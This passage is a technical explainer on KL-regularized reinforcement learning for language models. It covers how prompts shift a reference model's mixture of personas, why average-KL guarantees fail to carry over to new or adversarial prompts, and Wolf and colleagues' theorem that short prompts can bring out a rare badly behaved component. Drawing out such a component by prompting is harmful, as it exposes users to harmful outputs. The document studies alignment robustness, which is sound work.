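# How prompts and context decide which part of a reference model anchors a KL-regularized policy

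## How a prompt changes the reference that a policy is held to

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It produces a response by drawing one token after another. Developers first pretrain the model to predict a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, which often comes next, the model produces responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from an automatic check such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

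A learned reward model contains errors, and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a model trained only to maximise its score may exploit them. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that even a perfect reward would leave a problem, because the best strategy would be to put all probability on the single highest-scoring response. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, although some recent recipes omit it.

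The model in training is the policy, written $\pi(y|x)$, the probability of response $y$ given context $x$. The context is everything the model reads before it answers: the system prompt (instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation), the conversation so far, any documents, and the user's request. The earlier model is the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out a pipeline in which the reference is a frozen copy of either the fine-tuned model or the pretrained one. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the fine-tuned model as the de facto standard and criticizes the field for hardly asking which model should be the reference.

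The choice of reference model only partly determines what the policy is held to. The reference's parameters stay frozen, but its distribution over responses changes with the context. If an operator adds a line to the system prompt, the policy is held to a different distribution from the same model.

### The objective, and its solution on each context

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For one context, with the definition that Tang and Munos (2025) give in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, it is

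$$k(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if the policy sometimes gives a response that has zero probability under the reference.

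The KL divergence averages over the policy's responses, not the reference's, so it is much smaller for a policy that drops a rare kind of answer than for one that gives only that kind. If the reference gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, a policy that never gives it but otherwise keeps the reference's proportions has a divergence of about 0.01 nats. A policy that gives only that kind of answer, again in the reference's proportions, has a divergence of 4.6 nats.

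Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y) - \beta\, k(x)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $D$ is the distribution of training contexts (the training prompt mix) and $\beta$, the KL coefficient, sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, write the objective in this form. The average over $D$ on the outside deserves attention, since it is the only place where the choice of training prompts enters.

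For any single context the best policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it with a Lagrange multiplier and shows that no other policy does as well. There is also a shorter argument, which appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). The expected reward minus the penalty equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$. The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

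The reward reweights the responses that the reference already gives in that context. With a large $\beta$, the weights are nearly equal and the policy stays close to the reference. As $\beta$ shrinks, probability concentrates on the highest-reward responses the reference could give. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

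The solution does not depend on $D$. If the policy could choose a separate distribution for each context, it would reach $\pi^*$ on every context that appears in training, however rare. The objective sets no target for contexts that never appear. Real networks cannot choose each distribution separately because they use the same parameters for all contexts, so an update made for one prompt changes the answers to others.

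The closed form describes the objective as written, but code sometimes optimises a different one. Tang and Munos found that several open-source projects compute the gradient of the KL penalty incorrectly. Differentiating the simplest sample estimate of the KL divergence yields a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Differentiating a popular alternative estimate gives, on average, the gradient of the divergence with its two arguments swapped.

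The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected token-level divergences, taken along responses that the policy itself writes:

$$k(x) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\left[\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

In a short proof in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), the policy and the reference both condition at each step on the prompt and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, so a response becomes part of its own context as it grows. If the policy opens an answer in an unusual way, the rest of the answer is compared with what the reference would generate after that opening.

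These token-level terms can be very uneven. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, the next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one training recipe and more than 98% for another. The differences at the few remaining positions had a large effect on accuracy. For the second recipe, the team had the base model generate responses but substituted the trained model's choice at under 4% of tokens, about 38 per response. Accuracy rose from about 8% to over 25%, the level of the trained model. The team measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL but bounded and symmetric, so its divergence figures cannot be converted into KL values in nats.

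### The reference as a mixture of personas

A few lines of context can change the reference's behaviour a lot. One explanation treats the reference as a blend of personas, meaning characters with stable traits that a model can enact in its text. Pretraining data contains text by both careful and reckless people, and a good predictor has to infer which sort of text it has been given to continue it well.

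Write $q_j$ for the text distribution that goes with persona $j$, and $w_j$ for that persona's weight before the model has read anything. Then

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) = \sum_j w_j(x)\, q_j(y|x), \qquad w_j(x) = \frac{w_j\, q_j(x)}{\sum_i w_i\, q_i(x)}.$$

The second equation is Bayes' rule. A context that is more likely under one persona than under the others raises that persona's weight, and the response then comes from the reweighted blend. With two personas, the odds after reading the context equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the context's probabilities under the two personas.

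Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, call the general version of this idea the latent posterior model. They show that if the training sequences come from a two-stage process, in which a hidden source is drawn and then generates the text, the predictor with the lowest possible loss is exactly this kind of mixture. A network reaches that ideal only in the limit of infinite data, infinite capacity and perfect optimisation, and real networks approximate it to varying degrees. Fan uses the same construction with hidden tasks in place of hidden sources, and notes that the order of the examples in a prompt can affect actual transformers (the standard design of language models), although it makes no difference to the idealised predictor.

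An experiment in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) suggests what the updating might look like. The experimenters had a model write responses in character, then fed those responses back under either the original role prompt or a generic instruction to be a helpful assistant, and measured how improbable each token was under the model. The opening tokens were far more surprising under the generic prompt, but over the next several dozen tokens the average surprise fell toward the level under the role prompt. The paper interprets this as probability moving from the default assistant to the role as evidence comes in. That fits the mixture, but a predictor with nothing like a persona inside would also produce a falling curve if it picked up the local style.

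Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to deployed assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*, but say they are unsure how complete it is. For now, the mixture is a model, useful because we can work out its consequences by hand. The test against trained networks comes later.

### Two personas and two prompts

Suppose a reference has only two personas. The careful one has weight 0.99 and gives a harmful response one time in a thousand. The reckless one has weight 0.01 and gives a harmful response half the time. For simplicity, assume these harm rates are the same in every context.

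An ordinary prompt is equally likely under both personas, so it leaves their weights at 0.99 and 0.01. The reference then does harm at a rate of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6%. Most of that harm comes from the reckless persona, but a tester would only see a model that rarely does harm.

If a context is 1,000 times more likely under the reckless persona, the odds for that persona rise from 1:99 to 1000:99, a weight of about 0.91. The probability of harm then rises to about 45.5%, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

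Likelihood ratios multiply along a text, so a short passage can produce a factor of 1,000. Ten tokens, each twice as likely under the reckless persona given what precedes it, produce a factor of 1,024. A context only 10 times likelier under the reckless persona raises the probability of harm to roughly 4.7%, and one 100 times likelier raises it to about 25%.

Suppose next that the policy is an exact copy of the reference. It still does harm 45.5% of the time on the cued prompt, and the KL penalty does nothing to prevent this because the policy's divergence from the reference is zero on both the ordinary and cued prompts.

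Suppose a policy had learned from reward in both places, with a reward of 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one. If $\beta$ is about 0.217, the closed form multiplies the odds of a harmless response by 100.

| | Ordinary prompt | Cued prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the reckless persona in the reference | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Harm rate of the reference | 0.6% | 45.5% |
| KL divergence of an exact copy | 0 | 0 |
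| Harm rate of the reward-optimal policy | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| KL divergence of the reward-optimal policy | 0.006 nats | 0.56 nats |

The optimal policy is much safer in both columns, but it has to move about a hundred times as far from the reference on the cued prompt as on the ordinary one. Capping the divergence at, say, 0.01 nats on every prompt would not change the result on the ordinary prompt, but it would prevent most of the improvement on the cued one.

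In the example, the reckless persona still supplies most of the responses to the cued prompt after training. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) works out a closely related case, with hidden reasoning styles instead of personas and correct answers instead of harmless ones. Under a pass-or-fail reward, training multiplies the weight of each style by $1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\mu$, where $\mu$ is the style's success rate under the reference. With the example's numbers, the reckless persona's weight on the cued prompt falls only from 0.91 to about 0.84. Harm therefore falls almost entirely because the reward screens out that persona's harmful answers, and hardly at all because the careful persona returns. This distinction doesn't affect the total harm in the example, where the reward catches every harmful response, but it would if the reward missed some kinds of harm.

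### Drift and reference value

The example separates two things that can go wrong on a new prompt, and people easily confuse them because both make the assistant behave badly.

One is drift, the policy's departure from the reference on a given context, which $k(x)$ measures. Training may keep the policy close to the reference on the training prompts while changes to the shared parameters move it away on other prompts. Suppose that on an unfamiliar but harmless-looking request, the reference keeps its 0.6% harm rate but the policy answers only as the reckless persona, which raises its harm rate to 50%. The divergence on that prompt can reach but not exceed 4.6 nats (the logarithm of 1 over the persona's weight of 0.01), however long the response is, because the reference already contains the reckless persona at that weight. Oh and colleagues describe one way training could leave room for such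 a gap. Reinforcement learning without persona prompts adjusts the policy around the model's default styles, and a persona prompt at test time can then shift weight onto styles where training never calibrated the adjustment.

The other is low reference value. Let $V_{\text{ref}}(x)$ measure how well the reference behaves on context $x$. In the example, this is the probability of a harmless response, which is 0.994 on the ordinary prompt and about 0.545 on the cued one. When $V_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is low, the policy may behave badly because it matches the reference exactly.

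The policy's value on a context is the reference value plus the change due to drift, which can be positive or negative. Drift lowers harm from 45.5% to 0.8% on the cued prompt and raises it on the unfamiliar request.

The KL divergence on the failing prompt is large in the case of drift but may be zero in the case of low reference value. The two failures also need different repairs. A stronger penalty on prompts of the failing kind is a sensible response to drift, but it makes low reference value worse because it ties the policy more tightly to the behaviour that needs to change. Low reference value calls for a better reference, or for a reward that covers those contexts and a $\beta$ small enough to let the policy move.

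The policy that copies the reference exactly has zero average KL divergence on any mix of prompts, but its average harm depends on the mix. If the training mix $D$ contains only ordinary prompts, average harm in training is 0.6%. Let $Q$ be the distribution of contexts that the assistant meets in deployment. If one in ten of these contexts carries the cue, average harm under $Q$ is about 5.1%. If an adversary picks every context, average harm is 45.5%, or higher with a stronger cue.

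A developer who trains with the penalty can know, at best, that $k(x)$ is small on average over $D$. Does that guarantee carry over to deployment prompts, and to prompts chosen to break it? And where the policy does stay close to the reference, is the reference's behavior on those prompts worth staying close to?

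## What an average over training prompts proves about other prompts

After training with a KL penalty, a developer usually has one number to go on, a limit $K$ on the average divergence over training prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[k(x)] \le K.$$

The limit $K$ can come from measurement or from the objective. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so its penalty is initially zero. If the penalized objective is no lower after training than before, the average penalty $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_D[k]$ cannot exceed the average gain in reward. A gain of 0.1 with $\beta = 0.05$ therefore gives $K = 2$ nats.

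### From the average to a single prompt

Score each response between 0 and 1, and let $V_\pi(x)$ be the policy's expected score on context $x$, as $V_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference's. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. The two expected scores cannot differ by more than this distance, and Pinsker's inequality puts it at no more than $\sqrt{k(x)/2}$. So

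$$V_\pi(x) \ge V_{\text{ref}}(x) - \sqrt{k(x)/2}.$$

At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the policy can score at most 0.1 below the reference, but at 2 nats the inequality allows any score on the scale.

Pinsker's inequality is also loose for rare behaviour. Suppose the reference produces harmful responses 0.6% of the time and $k(x)$ is 0.01 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the policy's harm rate to 7.7%. Grouping all responses into harmful and harmless gives a tighter bound. Grouping cannot increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the policy's and the reference's harm rates is also at most 0.01 nats, which limits the policy's harm rate to about 2%.

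Averaging Pinsker's inequality over the training mix gives $\mathbb{E}_D[V_\pi] \ge \mathbb{E}_D[V_{\text{ref}}] - \sqrt{K/2}$, because the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average. This bound is informative for the training mix if $K$ is well below 2.

If the average divergence over training prompts is at most $K$, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction $K/c$ of those prompts can have a divergence of $c$ or more. A larger fraction would push the average above $K$ by itself. For example, if $K$ is 0.02 nats, at most 1% of training prompts can have a divergence of 2 nats or more, but we can't tell from the average which ones.

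### From the training mix to another mix

An average under the deployment mix $Q$ is an average under $D$ in which each prompt has the weight $Q(x)/D(x)$. Since $k(x)$ is never negative, replacing every weight with the largest one can only raise the result:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[k] = \mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\frac{Q(x)}{D(x)}\,k(x)\right] \le M K, \qquad M = \sup_x \frac{Q(x)}{D(x)}.$$

Combining this with Pinsker's inequality gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[V_\pi] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[V_{\text{ref}}] - \sqrt{MK/2}$. If no prompt is more than twice as common in deployment as in training ($M = 2$) and $K$ is 0.02, the policy's average score is at most about 0.14 below the reference's. If some prompt is 200 times as common ($M = 200$), the bound is useless because it allows a loss greater than 1.

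The same step works for any nonnegative quantity, including the policy's own failure rate, $1 - V_\pi(x)$. If a developer has measured one failure in 10,000 over the training mix and knows that $M$ is at most 200, they can conclude that the failure rate under $Q$ is at most 2%. This argument doesn't use the reference or the KL penalty.

$M$ is a worst case over prompts, so one prompt that is rare in training and common later can make it huge. Two other inequalities use milder measures of the change in mix, but they require more knowledge of $k$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

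$$\mathbb{E}_Q[k] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(Q/D)^2\big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D\big[k^2\big]},$$

which needs the average of $k^2$. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality holds for any $\lambda > 0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[k] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,D) + \log \mathbb{E}_D\big[e^{\lambda k(x)}\big]\right).$$

Here $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,D)$ compares two mixes of prompts, not policies. The last term contains an exponential moment, the average of $e^{\lambda k(x)}$. $K$ alone does not determine this moment, because a few prompts with very large $k$ can barely change the average of $k$ yet make the average of $e^{\lambda k}$ enormous.

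### Two classes of prompt

Suppose prompts fall into two classes, and the divergence $k$ is the same for every prompt within a class. Class A makes up 99.9% of training prompts and has $k = 1$ nat. Class B makes up the other 0.1% and has $k = 1{,}001$ nats, roughly what a 1,000-token answer accumulates at 1 nat per token. The average divergence over training prompts is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,001 = 2 nats.

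In deployment, class B makes up 20% of prompts, perhaps because the product has reached users whose language was rare in the training set. The average is now 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1,001, or 201. The bounds are as follows.

| Bound on the deployment average | Value in nats | Needed besides the change in mix |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio, with $M = 200$ | 400 | The average of $k$ |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 202 | The average of $k^2$ |
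| Donsker–Varadhan, $\lambda = 1$ | 995 | The average of $e^{k}$ |
| Donsker–Varadhan, $\lambda \approx 0.0055$ | 201 | The average of $e^{0.0055k}$ |

The best choice of $\lambda$ reproduces the true value exactly, but picking it requires already knowing how $k$ varies over prompts. The density-ratio bound is loose here by a factor of two. It would be exact if class A had zero divergence and class B had 2,000 nats, which also averages to 2 nats over the training prompts.

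These two mixes are only 0.88 nats apart, and a much smaller shift can raise the average just as much. Let $k$ be 20,000 nats on 0.01% of training prompts and zero on the rest, so that $K$ is again 2. If that class grows to 1% of deployment, the average rises to 200, although the mixes are less than 0.04 nats apart. One can keep making the class rarer and its divergence larger, so no formula that uses only $K$ and $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,D)$ can bound the deployment average.

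*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for rewards instead of divergences. A quantity has heavy tails when its extreme values are not rare enough for its exponential moment to be finite. In that case, distributions within any given KL distance of the original can have arbitrarily large averages.

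A score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most 1, so a hundredfold rise in divergence does not mean that behaviour gets a hundred times worse. If we apply Pinsker's inequality to class A and assume the worst case for class B, the largest average loss the bound permits rises only from 0.71 to 0.77. But the bound now rules out nothing on class B, which makes up a fifth of deployment prompts. The drift there may have helped or harmed, and we cannot tell which from $K$.

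An exact optimum would not look like class B. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the closed-form solution $\pi^*$ multiplies no response's probability by more than $e^{R/\beta}$, so $k(x)$ is at most $R/\beta$ on every prompt where the policy equals $\pi^*$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is 20 nats. On a prompt where $k(x)$ exceeds this limit, copying the reference would score higher on the penalized objective. A developer who finds such prompts in the training set has reason to suspect interference through the shared parameters, or an error in the penalty code of the kind Tang and Munos found.

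### Prompts outside the training mix

If $D(x)$ is zero and $Q(x)$ is not for some prompt $x$, then $M$ and $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,D)$ are both infinite and every bound above is vacuous. The policy's answers to $x$ could be anything without changing $\mathbb{E}_D[k]$.

If $D$ contained only the training prompts themselves, the inequalities would not constrain the policy on most prompts in deployment, since few users type a prompt that appears word for word in the training set. $D$ is instead the distribution from which the developer sampled those prompts, so an unseen prompt can still have positive probability. But nobody can compute that probability for a given prompt, and for some kinds of prompt it is zero under any reasonable description of $D$, such as those with a system prompt for a tool that did not exist at the time of training.

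Shared parameters may also keep the policy close to the reference model on prompts like these, but $K$ does not guarantee this, so it has to be measured for each network.

### Zero divergence with a bad reference

Now suppose the developer has the strongest guarantee, that $k(x) = 0$ on every possible prompt. Then $V_\pi(x) = V_{\text{ref}}(x)$, and nothing in the argument prevents $V_{\text{ref}}(x)$ from being 0. The exact copy in the two-persona example was a milder case of this.

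The value guarantees derived from $K$ so far are all relative to the reference, so an absolute guarantee needs separate evidence about how the reference behaves under $Q$. Its performance on the training mix is weak evidence. If it fails on 0.6% of training responses and $M$ is 200, the density-ratio bound on its failure rate in deployment is 120%, which is uninformative because no failure rate can exceed 100%.

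### What published theorems assume about prompts

Several proofs about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's comparisons of responses, address a change of prompts or allow for one. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the question here. It analyses a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that adds a term for imitating good responses. DPO trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

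One of their corollaries covers a new prompt distribution, assuming the density ratio $M$ is finite. It bounds the policy's shortfall in true reward, compared with the best possible policy, at order $M/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of human comparisons. In the example with classes A and B, $M$ is 200, so the developer would need 40,000 times as many comparisons to get the same bound as without the shift.

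The corollary's comparison policy is optimal on every prompt, so the shortfall is never negative, as the density-ratio step requires. The bound also depends on the quality of the reference, although the corollary's notation doesn't show this separately from other factors. The underlying theorem includes the average divergence from the comparison policy to the reference. For a policy that always gives the single best response, this is the average of $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ for that response. The bound therefore gets worse as the best response becomes less probable under the reference, but this average is again over training prompts.

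To check the assumption, Liu and colleagues turned prompts from the training set and two benchmarks into vectors of 1,536 numbers and plotted them along the two main directions of variation in the training set. They concluded from the overlap that the condition "approximately holds". The plots cannot establish this, because the assumption concerns the single worst prompt, and because two sets of points can overlap in two dimensions while differing in the other 1,534. The policy Liu and colleagues trained beat ordinary DPO on both benchmarks (7.38 to 7.28 on one and win rates of 23.3% to 21.2% on the other, for the first of two model series), but average scores on ordinary requests hardly test a worst-case condition.

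Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove PAC-Bayes bounds on the gap between the objective as estimated on a sample and its true value. The gap has three parts: sampling error, error in the learned reward, and error from clipping the KL penalty. The bounds remain valid when the developer chooses the policy after seeing the data. Picking one of $m$ saved checkpoints adds only a small $\log m$ term inside the sampling error.

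In Tang and colleagues' theorem, the evaluation prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution that the guarantee is about. A second mix supplies the prompts on which people labelled preferences. Suppose the labelled prompts follow $D$ and the developer evaluates on $Q$. Tang and colleagues multiply the reward model's typical error by a coverage coefficient, which they show is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. The prompt factor is the first square root in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound above, about 6.4 in the example.

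The policy factor is the largest value, over all labelled prompts, of the root mean square of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the reference. On each prompt $x$, this root mean square is at least $e^{k(x)/2}$, and class B alone makes the factor exceed $e^{500}$. Since no reward error can exceed 1 in this setting, the bound is vacuous, even though the average divergence on the labelled prompts is 2 nats.

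Clipping also affects the measurement of $K$. Practitioners often clip each sampled log ratio at a threshold, because a few extreme values make the estimate noisy. Tang and colleagues recommend a threshold that clips a set fraction of the samples, and their formula gives about 4.4% for 10,000 prompts with four responses each, at 95% confidence. Class B supplies only 0.1% of the training samples, so the threshold would fall within class A's range and the clipped average would be near 1 nat. Tang and colleagues include the resulting distortion in their bound and note that more data does not remove it.

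*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a single distribution of prompts for both training and evaluation. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a context, chooses one action and receives a reward. Here the contexts are prompts and the actions are whole responses. The paper shows that KL regularization can reduce the number of samples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ from order $1/\epsilon^2$ to order $1/\epsilon$, given one of several coverage conditions.

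One of these conditions covers all policies whose divergence from the reference, averaged over the prompt mix, is within some limit. It requires that no such policy raises the probability of any response, on any prompt in the mix, by more than a fixed factor. The class A and B policy meets an average limit of 2 nats, but its average log ratio on class B is 1,001, so it must raise some response's probability by a factor of at least $e^{1001}$. The condition becomes plausible only for a narrower family of policies, such as those that exactly solve the objective for some bounded reward, where the factor is at most $e^{R/\beta}$.

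A second condition in the same paper extends beyond common prompts. It requires that any two candidate reward functions that nearly agree on the training mix also nearly agree on every prompt and response. If rewards are a linear function of a few known features, this condition holds when the training data vary in all the relevant directions, and it can then cover prompts that have zero probability in training. Knowledge of the reward carries over to those prompts because the reward is assumed to have this form. Nobody knows whether that assumption is true for a neural reward model that learns its own features.

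Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of the prompt mix by limiting the divergence separately for every prompt $x$. If $k(x) \le \epsilon$ everywhere, then $\mathbb{E}_Q[k] \le \epsilon$ for every $Q$, including mixes with entirely new prompts. For rewards with heavy tails, they replace KL with Rényi divergence, which weights large probability ratios more heavily and is never smaller than KL. This limits how far the policy's average reward can exceed the reference's, so a faulty reward model cannot push the policy's average score arbitrarily far above the reference's.

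Ordinary training uses a single $\beta$ for all prompts, which corresponds to a limit on the average divergence over training prompts. The divergence can still vary greatly between prompts. Limiting it on each prompt separately would generally require a separate coefficient for each, and training could enforce those limits only on the prompts it samples.

### Whether robust training varies the prompts

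Distributionally robust optimization trains against the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, which is a set of distributions around the training data. Its protection against a new prompt mix depends on which parts of the data the worst case may change.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains the policy to maximise the reward minus the KL penalty under the worst prompt distribution within a set distance of the training one. Because the worst case is chosen with the penalty included, prompts with a large $k(x)$ tend to get extra weight, which is the right response to class B. For the reward model, the algorithm approximates the worst case by reweighting the examples in each small batch. This can't add weight to examples outside the batch, and only about 6% of batches of 64 contain a class B prompt.

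Other methods are presented as protection against a shift in preferences. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces two robust forms of DPO to address differences between users' preferences and annotators'. One uses a KL ambiguity set and the other a Wasserstein set, which is defined by how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes each example in such a method as a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, so the worst case can change the prompts too. According to the survey, a KL set reweights the examples, whereas a Wasserstein set lets them move within a limit set by a chosen measure of distance.

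Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, also describe their aim as robustness to preference shift. But their ambiguity set covers the joint distribution of the prompt, two responses and the difference in reward, so it includes any small enough change in the prompts alone.

All these methods therefore let the prompt mix vary, but in the joint sets, changes to it count against the same radius as every other change. *TPO* (2026) separates the allowed change into shifts between groups, shifts between prompts, and shifts in preferences for a given prompt, and states that no earlier method captures all three in one objective. Without this separation, a developer cannot easily tell how much the prompt mix can change within a given radius.

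In the example, a KL set over prompts alone with a radius of 0.1 nats lets class B grow from 0.1% to about 3.7%. Protecting against the actual deployment mix, where class B is 20%, takes a radius of 0.88 nats. No radius adds a prompt that training lacks, because any distribution that includes one is infinitely far away in KL. A Wasserstein set can include new prompts, but only those that its cost function places near training prompts.

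The guarantees for these methods also do not limit $k(x)$. For policies of a simple log-linear form, the robust DPO paper proves that the error in the learned parameters shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ examples. Sahu and Wells improve this to $n^{-1/2}$ with linear rewards. Both rates describe how quickly training approaches the best robust policy, which may still do badly on some mix in the set. Sahu and Wells also assume coverage, which requires the features of paired responses to differ by a minimum amount in every direction, under every distribution in the ambiguity set and at every round of training.

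### What a developer could check

The average $K$ is easy to estimate, since it takes only sampled responses and their probabilities under two models, but the estimate can miss rare classes. A sample of 1,000 training prompts has a 37% chance of containing none from class B, in which case the developer would measure an average of 1 nat. Tang and colleagues show that drawing more responses per prompt does not reduce the error from having too few prompts. For a fixed total number of responses, their error bound is lowest with one response per prompt.

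Logging $k(x)$ for each prompt, without clipping, is better than logging the average. In the example, class B accounts for half of the total divergence, so a list of the highest values would reveal it if the sample contained any class B prompts. The list would also show any training prompts with $k(x)$ above $R/\beta$. This kind of check doesn't work for an exponential moment, because the prompts that dominate it are the ones most likely to be missing from the sample.

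A developer can roughly estimate the density ratio bound $M$ by grouping prompts by features visible in logs, such as language, length, the presence of a system prompt and the use of tools, and dividing each group's share in deployment by its share in training. This assumes that the prompts within each group stay the same, and the developer still can't determine a worst case over individual strings. Absolute continuity, the condition that the policy never gives a response with zero probability under the reference, holds by construction for models that assign some probability to every token. The coverage coefficients can therefore be finite, but they may still be extremely large.

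Once deployment has begun, the developer can estimate $\mathbb{E}_Q[k]$ and $\mathbb{E}_Q[V_{\text{ref}}]$ more directly, by computing $k(x)$ on logged deployment prompts and scoring the reference's own answers to them. These estimates need no theorem about transfer, but they hold only for users like those in the log. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts include none with a large divergence, then with 95% confidence such prompts make up less than 0.1% of the mix.

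No sample of prompts can confirm a limit that holds for every $x$. If an attacker always sends the same prompt $x$, the density ratio is $1/D(x)$. So for a prompt that turns up once in a million training draws, the bound is one million times $K$.

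## Theory of prompts that bring out a badly behaved component

A very large density ratio allows for a prompt on which the policy behaves terribly, but doesn't prove that one exists. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that such prompts exist if the model is a mixture with a badly behaved component that meets certain conditions. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, concerns how much text it would take to bring out the bad component of a finished model, and doesn't involve a KL penalty or training prompts.

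### The theorem

Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. They judge a model by the expected score of the next sentence it writes, and they split its distribution over whole texts in two:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

Here $P_-$ is the badly behaved component, $P_+$ is everything else, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $P_-$ before the model has read anything.

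The theorem assumes that $P_-$ behaves badly after any prompt, with an expected score of at most some negative number $\gamma$. It also assumes that text from $P_-$ stays distinguishable from text from $P_+$, in the sense that as $P_-$ generates successive sentences, the KL divergence from $P_-$ to $P_+$ for the next sentence exceeds some fixed number $d$ of nats on average. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $d$, but here $\beta$ is already the KL coefficient.)

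Under these conditions, Theorem 1 guarantees that for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt of

$$\frac{\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4}{d}$$

sentences after which the whole model's expected score is below $\gamma + \epsilon$.

The proof tracks the odds of the bad component $P_-$ against $P_+$. These start at $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$, and a prompt $s$ multiplies them by $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$. The logarithm of this ratio averages more than $dn$ over texts of $n$ sentences drawn from $P_-$, so it exceeds $dn$ for at least one such text. Using that text as the prompt raises the odds above $\alpha e^{dn}/(1-\alpha)$. The model's next sentence then comes from a mixture of the two components. Because scores span a range of 2, the mixture's expected score exceeds that of $P_-$ by at most twice the remaining weight on $P_+$. This bound falls below $\epsilon$ when $n$ is large enough.

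For Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for $\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$ and 5 to 20 for $d$. With values of 20 and 10, and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the guaranteed length is (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.4 sentences. The weight $\alpha$ is about two in a billion in this case, so a tester sampling the model without a prompt would almost never see the component. If each sentence supplies exactly 10 nats, the odds of the bad component are 1 to 22,000 after one sentence, 1 to 1 after two, and 22,000 to 1 after three. Across the suggested ranges, the guaranteed length runs from about 1.1 to 6.7 sentences.

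Making the component ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats to the numerator, which lengthens the required prompt by about a quarter of a sentence at $d = 10$. Under an extra assumption that limits how much the log ratio varies, Wolf and colleagues show that most texts typical of the bad component have the same effect once they are long enough, so the result doesn't depend on finding one unusual string.

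### System prompts, refusals and repeated sampling

A system prompt that encourages good behaviour supplies evidence for $P_+$, which later text has to outweigh. Theorem 2 bounds how much more text is enough. For a system prompt of $m$ sentences, the guaranteed length grows by

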